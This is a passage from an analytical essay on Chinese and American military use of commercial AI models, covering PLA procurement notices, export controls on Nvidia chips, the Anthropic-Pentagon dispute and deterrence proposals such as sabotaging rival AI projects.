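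The PLA wanted software to forecast unrest from news and social media, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of its requests were for ways to find submarines and track satellites, which makes sense for an army worried about American strength under the sea and in space. It also requested a library of fake video and audio built from material in at least ten languages and, separately, portable deepfake equipment for use in Tibet. The PLA also hopes that software that recommends decisions will make up for weaknesses in its officer corps.

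The researchers think the army published these requests to reach companies that had never worked for it, so military-civil fusion may itself be a reason why outsiders can read them. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were for experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems.

These documents are better evidence of military purpose than any photograph of a data centre, but the figure of 9,000 should be interpreted carefully. The definition of "AI-related" includes virtual-reality equipment and smart manufacturing as well as language models, and the figure omits classified projects. Many requests were vague or covered several tasks, so the researchers did not count how many concerned each task. They also don't cite individual requests, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online. Other scholars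 therefore can't look up the originals, though they can write to the researchers with questions.

Even with the buyer's own wording, the researchers could not always separate military from civilian uses. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean an object that a satellite is observing, and some requests for space "algorithms" may have concerned ordinary orbital mechanics. Tracking fish migrations overlaps with tracking submarines, and fog forecasts are useful to any ship. For maritime requests, the researchers assumed a military or security purpose because the army was the customer. This is a reasonable inference from the buyer's identity, similar to the one an analyst makes about a data centre on a military base.

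The same three researchers list obstacles to these plans in a *Foreign Affairs* article, summarised in The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. The PLA has little combat experience and lacks much of the data that military AI needs, such as classified images of foreign equipment and the electronic signatures of radars. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick use the procurement data to argue for tighter limits on chip sales. The people who can see the documents also have a position on what to do about them, though that doesn't make the data wrong.

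Much of China's military AI also has little to do with commercial language models. Hindustan Times' *China trains AI-controlled weapons with learning from hawks, coyotes* describes a patent that engineers at a military-linked university received in April 2024. They trained defensive drones to pick out the weakest attacker, as a hawk chooses its prey, and trained the attacking drones to dodge like doves. In a five-against-five test, the defenders destroyed all the attackers in 5.3 seconds. The patent doesn't establish that the swarm can do this in wind or under radio jamming. Even if it can, an observer would learn nothing about DeepSeek from it, because a defence university developed the system.

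### Tenders that name DeepSeek and Qwen

In October 2025 Reuters published a review of hundreds of research papers, patents and procurement records that looked for signs of commercial AI in Chinese military work. About a dozen tenders from PLA-linked organisations that year mentioned DeepSeek, according to Taiwan News. *Deepseek emerges as key AI partner in China’s military research* (The Decoder) reports that only one tender named Qwen, Alibaba's family of models. Thirty-five patent filings mentioned Nvidia hardware. Some of this hardware is now under export restrictions, but a filing doesn't show whether an institution bought its chips before the September 2022 ban on the A100 and H100 (DroneXL, 2025).

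The most concrete product was the P60, a vehicle that the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled in February 2025. NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms* describes it as able to carry out combat-support operations by itself at 50 kilometres per hour, "powered by DeepSeek". DeepSeek had become widely known only the month before, so Norinco may have added the model quickly, or it may have used the name to promote a vehicle already well into development. "Powered by" could mean that DeepSeek drives the vehicle or only that it interprets spoken commands. A language model would be a strange choice for steering at that speed.

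A military tender may never lead to a system in use. If half of the dozen DeepSeek tenders led to a contract, half of those contracts to a working product, and half of those products to regular service, only one or two systems would have reached the troops. These proportions are hypothetical, but counting all twelve tenders as fielded systems assumes, unrealistically, that every one succeeded at every stage.

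The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) added a more detailed set of notices in a joint report on 20 November. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes five of these notices. The GLM models in the first notice come from Zhipu, also known as Z.ai.

| Date of notice | Models named | What the army wanted |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | GLM | A model on a military office network, with local adaptation |
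| January 2026 | Qwen and DeepSeek | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Software and agent development on a network with no internet access |
| 2 July 2026 | DeepSeek or Qwen | Help with medical records and clinical decisions |
| 10 July 2026 | DeepSeek | "Intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" in a cyber training range |

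The May notice was a request for comments, an even earlier stage than a tender. Five notices that investigators selected can't establish a trend, although the list looks like a progression from office work to command. They show that the army's interest extends well beyond DeepSeek. One notice is unrelated to fighting, since a military hospital needs accurate records as any hospital does.

American companies have chosen some of the same products. Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised versions of Qwen for customer support. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the maker of the Cursor programming tool, built its own coding model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The companies liked these models because they were cheap and flexible, and anyone can run them on private machines. An army with an isolated network would value the same qualities.

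### Did the makers agree?

Several of the notices specified models that run inside the army's own network, where the army can install open-weight models without telling the developer. In a 2025 statement to Reuters, which The Jerusalem Post printed, the State Department nevertheless claimed that DeepSeek "has willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence operations. The tenders can't show whether DeepSeek was willing, though American intelligence may have evidence that it was.

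In November 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on a version of Meta's Llama. Meta said any use by the PLA was unauthorised. Few people concluded that Meta was working for Beijing, and DeepSeek deserves the same benefit of the doubt when the only evidence is that its model was mentioned in a tender.

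Hackers use open models without permission too. World Journal's *黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, summarising a CNN report of December 2026, says that an FBI alert listed Zhipu's model among several that work with Artex, an open-source hacking tool. American officials suspect that intruders used Artex to enter an unclassified network serving the CIA. Investigators can learn something from this about what the model can do, but not whom Zhipu works with.

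The House committees did find some evidence linking Zhipu to the Chinese military. They reported that people associated with the 1st Bureau of the PLA's Cyberspace Force, which they understood to handle signals intelligence, cyber espionage and electronic warfare, had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. American intelligence agencies usually use that phrase for information that is plausible and credibly sourced but not well corroborated. The committees did not say what anyone discussed, so the visitors might have been commissioning an espionage tool or attending a sales presentation.

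Four of Zhipu's founders also worked on a research project partly funded by a Beijing institute between 2018 and 2021. In September 2026 MI5, the British security service, accused the institute of having "very strong ties" to China's main spy agency. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* notes that it is not known whether the founders were aware of such ties. China's national science foundation also funded the project, which aimed, among other things, to analyse social media and map connections between people. Advertisers also want these capabilities, but few would need the database of "China-related key persons" that the project planned.

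### The purpose of the House report

The committees focused mostly on American businesses. Over seven months they obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, consulted AI developers and security executives, and received classified briefings. None of their five main findings concerns the Chinese army's use of AI, and the annex on Zhipu and the Cyberspace Force is at most a page long. Another annex is classified, so the public cannot judge whether the committees have stronger evidence than they published.

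Chairmen Garbarino and Moolenaar are both Republicans with a policy to promote. They had already settled on the national security risks of Chinese models as their subject when they announced the investigation in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). In the finished report, they wrote that they began the inquiry because they believed AI was following the path of Huawei, whose cheap equipment American networks had to remove. They announced the results under the title *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (House Select Committee on China, 2026). Their twelve recommendations include a ban on Chinese models in federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

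Uren liked one of the recommendations very much but called the committees' account of the security risks to American companies "a bit handwavy". The procurement notices are a stronger part of the committees' work because they include dates and specific wording that another researcher could in principle confirm. The committees' motives matter more for what the investigators left out, since investigators with this purpose had little reason to collect notices for canteen software or to compare China's purchases with the Pentagon's.

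### American models in Chinese military research

In July 2026, Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents on distillation in an article that Military Times reprinted. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, had analysed over 60 of the papers. Reuters verified the literature and found about two dozen more cases with military links.

The clearest case is the work of Unit 96941, a military intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing. Its researchers wanted a model that could describe military source code, but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They therefore had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize code, trained a Chinese model on the summaries, and planned to run that model entirely inside military networks. Reuters described the code they gave GPT-3.5 as sensitive, which seems inconsistent with their concern for secrecy. At the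 North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers had Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku write artificial training data for a system that monitors social media.

Cheung thinks the researchers are systematically capturing the reasoning of Western models, which is much harder to teach than correct answers. Cheung may be right, but the two American models in these examples were modest. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022, and Haiku was the smallest model in the Claude 3 family.

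Some of the examples with a more direct military use don't involve an American model, as far as Reuters' account goes. The PLA's National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that it would fit on a drone and work when communications failed. The Academy of Military Sciences did something similar for target recognition in simulated operations at sea. Because an army can also distil its own models, the eighty papers on distillation should not all be counted as cases of copying American AI.

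Reuters and Cheung looked for papers about distillation, so their sample can't show how large a share of Chinese military research depends on it. Academics also publish to advance their careers, and much of their published work is never used outside the laboratory. The papers do establish that some military researchers used American models and were willing to say so in print. Anthropic replied that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. OpenAI did not respond. Use by military researchers doesn't by itself prove that a company is helping the PLA, since they used models from both American companies.

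### How Beijing and the Chinese companies reply

Chinese officials have answered accusations of copying through distillation more readily than questions about the army. They rejected the accusations as American "hegemonism" and said that US companies do similar things. *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (Stan, 2026) reports the foreign ministry's response to a US security advisory in September 2026. *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's statement in October.

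When Reuters asked about military uses in 2025, Alibaba declined to comment, and China's defence ministry, DeepSeek and Norinco did not respond. The following year, the PLA and the foreign ministry did not respond to Reuters' questions about the distillation papers. By contrast, when the United States restricted Zhipu's access to American technology in 2025, alleging that the company had helped China's military, Zhipu said the decision "lacked factual basis".

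A Chinese company's silence is poor evidence for or against its working with the military. Confirming that it was helping the army would invite sanctions, and indignantly denying it might look unpatriotic at home. A company with no military customers would probably keep quiet too.

A foreign observer could reasonably conclude that the Chinese army wants commercial language models and has tried to buy systems built on several of them, and that some of its researchers have experimented with American models. The evidence is not enough to conclude that combat units rely on any particular model, that DeepSeek or Moonshot agreed to military use, or that China is preparing to attack anyone.

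### The Pentagon's contracts

American officials announce much about military AI purchases that Chinese officials would disclose only in tender documents. In June 2025 the Pentagon awarded OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes in both "warfighting" and administration. In July it announced agreements with Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's company xAI, each with the same limit. The government may spend up to $800 million under the four agreements, less than 0.1 per cent of the Pentagon's annual budget, but actual spending may be lower.

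In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a website that offers general-purpose models to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with a government version of Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon later announced that it would add xAI's Grok and OpenAI's ChatGPT. The Pentagon said that more than a million people had used the site by February 2026. GenAI.mil is for unclassified work, so much of the use is probably office work. The user count does not distinguish a sergeant who asks for a summary of the travel regulations from an officer who plans the movement of a brigade.

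The Maven Smart System, software from the data company Palantir, is closer to combat. It combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and choose targets. In May 2025 the Pentagon raised the ceiling of its main Maven contract to nearly $1.3 billion, well above the four model contracts combined. Maven is a military product, but it can incorporate commercial language models.

Reports of American operational use also go further than anything in the Chinese documents. In February 2026 *The Wall Street Journal* reported, citing unnamed sources, that American forces had used Claude through Palantir's software in the January raid that captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. The report did not establish what Claude contributed, which could have ranged from translating documents to analysing intelligence. The House committees identified no live operation in which the Chinese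 military had used DeepSeek.

### What American companies permit

The leading American developers relaxed their rules on military work within about thirteen months. In January 2024 OpenAI removed an explicit ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy but kept its ban on using its models to develop weapons. In November 2024 Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and their contractors, days after the news about ChatBIT. In February 2025 Google dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms. Anthropic began offering Claude to defence and intelligence agencies through Palantir in November 2024 and released special models for classified work in June 2025.

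The US military's ties to AI companies go beyond contracts. In June 2025 the US Army swore in four technology executives as part-time lieutenant colonels to advise it on new technology, including the chief technology officers of Meta and Palantir and the chief product officer of OpenAI. If the PLA had commissioned senior managers from DeepSeek and Alibaba, American officials would surely have cited it as proof of military-civil fusion.

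Defenders of the American arrangement would reply that its executives volunteer and its companies are free to refuse. The legal difference is real, and Anthropic tested it in early 2026.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic had accepted military work but would not let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to write permission for "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic refused to drop either restriction.

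The Pentagon said it had no intention of using Claude for either purpose, but it objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. Hegseth set a deadline of 27 February and threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers through whom an adversary might sabotage American systems. He also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government direct companies to meet defence needs. Amodei pointed out that the threats were contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential.

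When the deadline passed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon and some others up to six months to do so. Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. OpenAI reached its own agreement that day to put models on the Pentagon's classified networks. OpenAI said its agreement also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and kept humans responsible for the use of force. After criticism, it added clearer wording on surveillance.

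Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, but on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a designation made under a separate law. As of April 2026, Anthropic could therefore work with other agencies but remained shut out of Pentagon contracts, and neither court had issued a final ruling. In their *Foreign Affairs* article, Probasco and colleagues called the government's treatment of the company concerning and argued that national security required closer partnerships with AI laboratories.

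The dispute made public a negotiation that governments and suppliers usually keep private, and a foreign analyst could read it in at least two ways. Perhaps the Pentagon wanted the surveillance and the weapons, since it went to such lengths to keep the option. Or perhaps it would have fought any supplier's veto, even over something it never planned to do. The Pentagon's conduct fits both explanations. The analyst can be more confident that an American company was able to refuse the government and take it to court, and that the government tried hard to penalize the company for refusing.

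A law that could compel a company to help the government shows only what the government might do. This applies both to China's intelligence law, which people often cite as proof that Chinese companies serve the state, and to the US Defense Production Act. American companies do have much better protection, including independent judges.

### How China reads American AI

Chinese officials present the United States as the reckless party. In March 2026 Jiang Bin, a spokesman for the defence ministry, criticised the unrestricted military use of AI and warned against letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions. He said the future shown in the American film *The Terminator* might one day come true. The statement has obvious propaganda value, since China's own military has asked for AI to find and track targets, but it also fairly describes a worry that many Americans share.

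Chinese defence specialists sound anxious about China's weaknesses when they write for each other. Sam Bresnick, who co-wrote the procurement study, earlier reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles for CSET. He found that many of the writers thought China lagged behind the United States in military AI and doubted that the systems were trustworthy enough. These writers may exaggerate American strength to win funding, just as the US Air Force exaggerated Soviet missile numbers. Still, their concerns are consistent with the army's frequent requests for proposals to find American submarines and satellites, which it would not make if it thought little of those capabilities.

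Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul see a cycle in which each side's experiments encourage the other's. Some of the Chinese requests resemble American programmes, such as the Pentagon's Replicator initiative to buy large numbers of drones. Chinese planners could justify their purchases as a response to Replicator, and American planners could then cite those purchases in their next budget request.

A Chinese analyst who applied the four questions used for China to the United States would have solid grounds to call American commercial AI militarised. The defence secretary has demanded models for any lawful use. The leading developers have agreed to sell to the armed forces, and at least one model has reportedly been used in a raid on a foreign capital. The analyst would have far better evidence of a commercial developer's consent than any American analyst has about DeepSeek. She still could not tell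 from it whether Washington meant to defend Taiwan, coerce China or just reduce staff officers' paperwork.

### Comparing an open country with a secretive one

Some of the difference between the two records comes from what each country makes public. Reporters, congressional committees and judges force disclosures about the Pentagon, and no Chinese institution would force similar disclosures about the PLA. American companies also advertise defence contracts to investors, while Chinese companies have reason to hide theirs from the US government.

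Suppose an open country has 100 military AI projects and makes 90 per cent of them public, while a secretive country has 200 and makes 30 per cent public. A foreign observer would find 90 projects in the open country and 60 in the secretive one. She would think the open country was 50 per cent more active, when it had half as many projects.

An analyst in Washington can't correct the figures without knowing what share each country discloses, and that share can change. The requests that Probasco and colleagues collected are no longer online. If notices naming DeepSeek became rare next year, she would have trouble telling whether the PLA had lost interest in the model or had stopped publishing the notices.

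## What states do when they cannot tell

A government that cannot tell whether a rival intends its AI for war still has to choose a policy. It can wait, withhold chips from the rival, try to stay ahead, or threaten to sabotage the projects that worry it. The United States has withheld chips and tried to stay ahead for several years. As far as the public knows, sabotaging a rival's AI projects is still only a proposal.

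### Thresholds and end-use rules

The main American chip controls date from 7 October 2022. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), they covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them, supercomputers and chipmaking. (The bureau is the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports.)

The bureau set a technical threshold of 4,800 for chips. A chip's score is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's A100 performs 624 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its score is 624 × 8 = 4,992. At first the rule applied only to chips that could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more, so Nvidia made a version for China, the A800, with slower connections. The bureau dropped the data-exchange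 condition a year later.

The end-use rules depended on what the buyer would do with the chips. Some chips below the threshold still needed a licence if the seller knew they were going into a large Chinese supercomputer or a factory for advanced chips.

Officials can check a chip against a threshold by reading its data sheet, but to apply an end-use rule they have to know how the chip is used after delivery, and the owner of a general-purpose chip can change its task in minutes. Suppose 100 Chinese companies apply for chips and ten of them would let the army use them. If officials can identify nine of the ten, they can approve everyone else and accept one leak, meaning one approved company that lets the army use its chips. If they can identify only two, eight remain among the other 98. A government that will tolerate only one leak can then approve about a dozen companies and has to refuse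 more than 80 others that may well be harmless.

Kot (2025) recounts in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* that since the 1990s the United States had approved dual-use exports to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen China's armed forces. For the most advanced chips, the United States has now replaced that distinction with restrictions on China as a whole.

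The Commerce Department justified the 2022 rules by pointing out that the Chinese army used supercomputers to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, said the United States was not seeking to decouple from China. But a government that wanted to hold back the entire Chinese economy would also restrict every company in China, and Kot quotes an analyst who thought holding back the economy was the real purpose. Because either motive would lead to the same chip controls, Beijing has the same difficulty reading American intent from them as Washington has reading Chinese intent from data centres.

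### The H200 licences

Since 2022 the United States has both tightened and loosened the controls. In April 2025 the Trump administration required licences even for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but reversed course that summer. In December President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, which scores about 15,800 on the bureau's scale, more than three times the 2022 limit.

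In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* lists the conditions. Sales to China could not exceed half of sales to American customers, an independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the buyer had to screen its own users. The United States also collected a 25 per cent tariff.

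The licences show that even a single government has trouble deciding which companies are military. On 19 November the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that the bureau had approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to China, out of 3.4 million requested. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, over 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. But Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not on the list when the bureau approved their licences. The Pentagon added them in February 2026, withdrew the addition, and listed them again in June. Alibaba also received permission for only 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it wanted, which suggests that officials had some reservations.

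The chips that the US approved for China were slow to arrive. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that no H200 had arrived by May and that an official described shipments in July as very few. Beijing had restricted imports to encourage companies to use Chinese processors, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to Financial Express. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November it said it had stopped shipping them but did not explain why.

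### Rented computing power

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, described in Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), covers chips that Chinese companies use but do not own. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will provide more than 12 million units of performance on the bureau's scale to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is the output of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. If the data centre's operator will not disclose enough about its customers, the rule treats the exporter as knowing that it needs a licence. Exporters also need licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the bureau thinks chips often reach China through these countries.

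Officials can apply the threshold and the test of where a company has its headquarters without knowing what anyone does with the chips. However, the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses videos or products for a user, if the company submits certain information. To apply this exemption, officials need to know what the chips are used for.

The licences from earlier in the year covered computing power inside China, and over a thousand times as much of it as the new threshold. An analyst in Beijing would struggle to find a single strategic purpose behind both decisions.

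Chinese officials saw an economic motive in the American chip restrictions. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that Washington was overstretching the idea of national security and suppressing China's high-tech industries. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Chen Hong, a Chinese academic quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, instead blamed domestic political pressure and power struggles between American departments. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) lends his view some support, describing the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access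 To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this unusual wording as a sign that the government had been divided.

The argument has not led to stricter rules for every chip. On 20 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saw no need yet to further limit exports of Nvidia's older chips to China, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia*.

### Does uncertainty drive the race?

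Kot mainly asks why the United States and China are racing to develop AI at all. The "race" here is a broad competition to develop AI and use it throughout the economy. Kot accepts American defence analyst Paul Scharre's argument that neither country spends on AI weapons at the abnormal rates that would make the competition an arms race.

Kot's answer is a form of the security dilemma in which states use subsidies and chip restrictions instead of building up arms. His main addition is that distinguishability depends on the country as well as the technology. He looks at how much control the state has over private companies and how closely the civilian and military industries are connected. The same chip is more worrying in a country whose government can easily order a company to hand over its work. This would explain why Washington worries less about a data centre in Japan than about one in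 China, although the US alliance with Japan would explain that too.

Kot tests the idea on one case, American export controls on China since the 1990s. He uses process tracing, following a sequence of events closely to see whether the supposed cause led to the effect. He argues that Xi Jinping's efforts to enlist more of Chinese society in national security made companies harder to classify, and that American officials responded by widening their restrictions. He also counts the Chinese organisations on the Entity List, the American register of foreign bodies that need special licences.

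This is a master's thesis of about 30,000 words, and Kot acknowledges that its single case can't show that the argument holds elsewhere. He also warns that the argument may encourage too neat a contrast between American free markets and Chinese state capitalism. The Pentagon's attempt to force Anthropic to drop its restrictions supports that warning. The thesis is also better at explaining why Washington uses export controls to hold back a competitor than at explaining why either country is racing to build so much AI.

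Profit is the most obvious alternative explanation. Companies build data centres because they expect customers, and would do so even if China and the United States were close allies. Kot discusses a stronger version from Paul Lushenko and Keith Carter, who blame entrepreneurs hoping to sell AI to armed forces. He replies that the evidence is anecdotal. He also describes Hugo Meijer's history of the policy fights over American technology trade with China, between officials who wanted strict controls, supporters of trade, and those who preferred simply to "run faster" than China.

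States may also race for prestige. The United States went to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union there, and would have wanted to even if it had known exactly what every Soviet rocket was for. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which does not depend on any doubt about Chinese intentions.

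The strongest alternative to Kot's explanation is existing political rivalry. Kot reviews an account by Andrew Kennedy and Darren Lim in which a rising power has to innovate to catch up, and the dominant power tries to cut off its supply of technology. A government that thinks this way would withhold a chip even if it knew the chip would only ever be used in a hospital, because a richer China could afford a stronger army later. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule and said America's best chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". He also mentioned keeping them out of ill-intentioned hands, so both explanations may well apply to him.

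Events since Kot submitted the thesis in May 2025 provide a rough test of his theory. Nothing suggests that Chinese companies had become easier to tell apart from the army by December, so the theory would predict controls at least as strict as before. Instead, Trump allowed sales of the H200 after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed people who said the official in charge of the bureau had pressed staff to approve sales faster. The stricter rule followed in November, shortly after Huang resigned.

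Commerce and domestic politics therefore explain the timing of these changes better than distinguishability does. Kot's idea is more useful for explaining the form of the rules. Officials ask where a company has its headquarters because they can't find out what it does with its chips.

China may also be racing less than Americans think. Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, American leaders who speed up AI development because they believe China is racing could bring about the race they fear.

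### Acting on suspicion

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro studied preventive war as a more violent response to uncertainty. In their model, one state can invest in weapons that would greatly increase its power, and its adversary can attack before the weapons are ready. If the adversary could see the investment, the threat of attack would deter the first state from arming, and there would be no war. If the investment is hidden, the first state is tempted to arm in secret and reveal the weapons once they are finished. Its adversary knows this and may attack without proof that the first state is arming.

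Debs and Monteiro also found that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch one against a country that isn't arming. An effective threat deters most states that would otherwise have armed, so a larger share of the states still under suspicion are not arming. Debs and Monteiro give the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as their example.

In a simplified form of this reasoning, a state acts if

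p × L > K

where p is the probability that a project is a military threat, L is the loss if it is, and K is the cost of acting. Take L as 100 and K as 25, and assume for the moment that an attack always works.

| | The project is dangerous | The project is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| The state acts | Pays 25 and avoids losing 100 | Pays 25 for nothing |
| The state waits | Loses 100 | Loses nothing |

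If p is 30 per cent, a state loses 30 on average by waiting and 25 by acting, so it acts, though seven times out of ten it will strike a harmless project. If p is 20 per cent, it waits, and one time in five it loses 100. Even a state that follows the rule perfectly will therefore make both mistakes. At 30 per cent, a state that knew which projects were dangerous would act only against those and lose 7.5 on average, so reliable knowledge would save it 17.5 of the 25 it now loses by acting.

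American policy towards Iraq involved both mistakes. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a nuclear weapons programme much larger than Western intelligence had suspected, which made later Iraqi denials harder to believe. In 2003 the United States invaded, partly because it believed that Iraq still had banned weapons programmes, and found no active ones. It had also badly underestimated K.

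An attack may also fail. If p is 30 per cent and the attack has an even chance of stopping the project, it prevents an average loss of 15 rather than 30, which no longer justifies the loss of 25 from attacking.

The same rule helps explain chip controls. If a government loses only 2 by withholding chips, it should withhold them whenever p is above 2 per cent. Measures with a small loss to the government therefore affect far more innocent companies than measures with a large one. The calculation usually leaves out what the innocent companies lose and the chance that their government will retaliate.

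### Threatening sabotage

L is far too small to justify bombing a data centre because its owner might someday schedule army fuel deliveries. L would be very large if the project might give one country lasting dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that superintelligence could give a country such dominance. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is the former Google chief who led the US federal commission on AI, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

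Hendrycks and colleagues propose deterrence through Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name refers to mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. Under MAIM, a state that made an aggressive bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might secretly spoil a training run, attack the data centre's computers or, at the extreme, bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that sabotage is fairly easy and that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers. To keep deterrence stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and allow some transparency about what happens inside them.

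The proposal partly avoids the question of intent. On this view, a state that built superintelligence and lost control of it would endanger everyone, however peaceful its aims. A rival would therefore need to know how close the project was to superintelligence, and could worry less about whether the military was behind it. But a project's progress is also hard to judge from outside.

Under the formula, if L is 10,000 and K is still 25, a state should act whenever p exceeds a quarter of one per cent. Almost any large data centre would exceed that threshold. A threat deters only if the other side can avoid punishment by behaving well. Here, restraint would not make a modest project safe, so its owner would have little reason to keep it modest.

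Nuclear deterrence has less of this weakness, because a state retaliates after an attack it can usually see, whereas sabotage under MAIM has to come before the harm. Hendrycks and colleagues cite as a precedent the American debate in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States held back, and China tested a bomb in 1964. The two countries have not fought a nuclear war, which suggests that those who wanted to strike overestimated L.

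In Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Fearon argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear forces. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could use decoys and move its weapons unpredictably. But Karl Mueller observes in the same volume that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. A president who wrongly expected a rival to destroy his country's nuclear forces might still attack first.

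In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold argued that states may miss a breakthrough that doesn't show in a rival's chips or data centres, or may mistake ordinary progress for a bid for dominance. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), doubted that sabotage would be dependable enough to deter anybody.

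Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered such criticism in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). They argued that deterrence has never required perfect information, and that large AI projects are hard to hide from a determined intelligence service because they have many employees and imperfect security. They also thought that rivals could settle on clearer limits over time.

Spies can learn more than satellites can, but specialists have misjudged even companies that work fairly openly. SemiAnalysis thought Chinese laboratories lacked the compute to reach the frontier only days before Moonshot released Kimi K3. That mistake caused SemiAnalysis some embarrassment, but a government that made the same kind of mistake under MAIM might bomb a harmless building or overlook a dangerous one.

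Secret sabotage may also fail to deter. Training runs often fail because of faulty chips or bad code, so the victim may not realise that anyone has attacked it, or may blame the wrong country. Kreps and colleagues include Mueller's warning that covert attacks are hard to attribute, which weakens any threat to punish them. An announced attack would convey the intended warning but would be far more likely to start a war.

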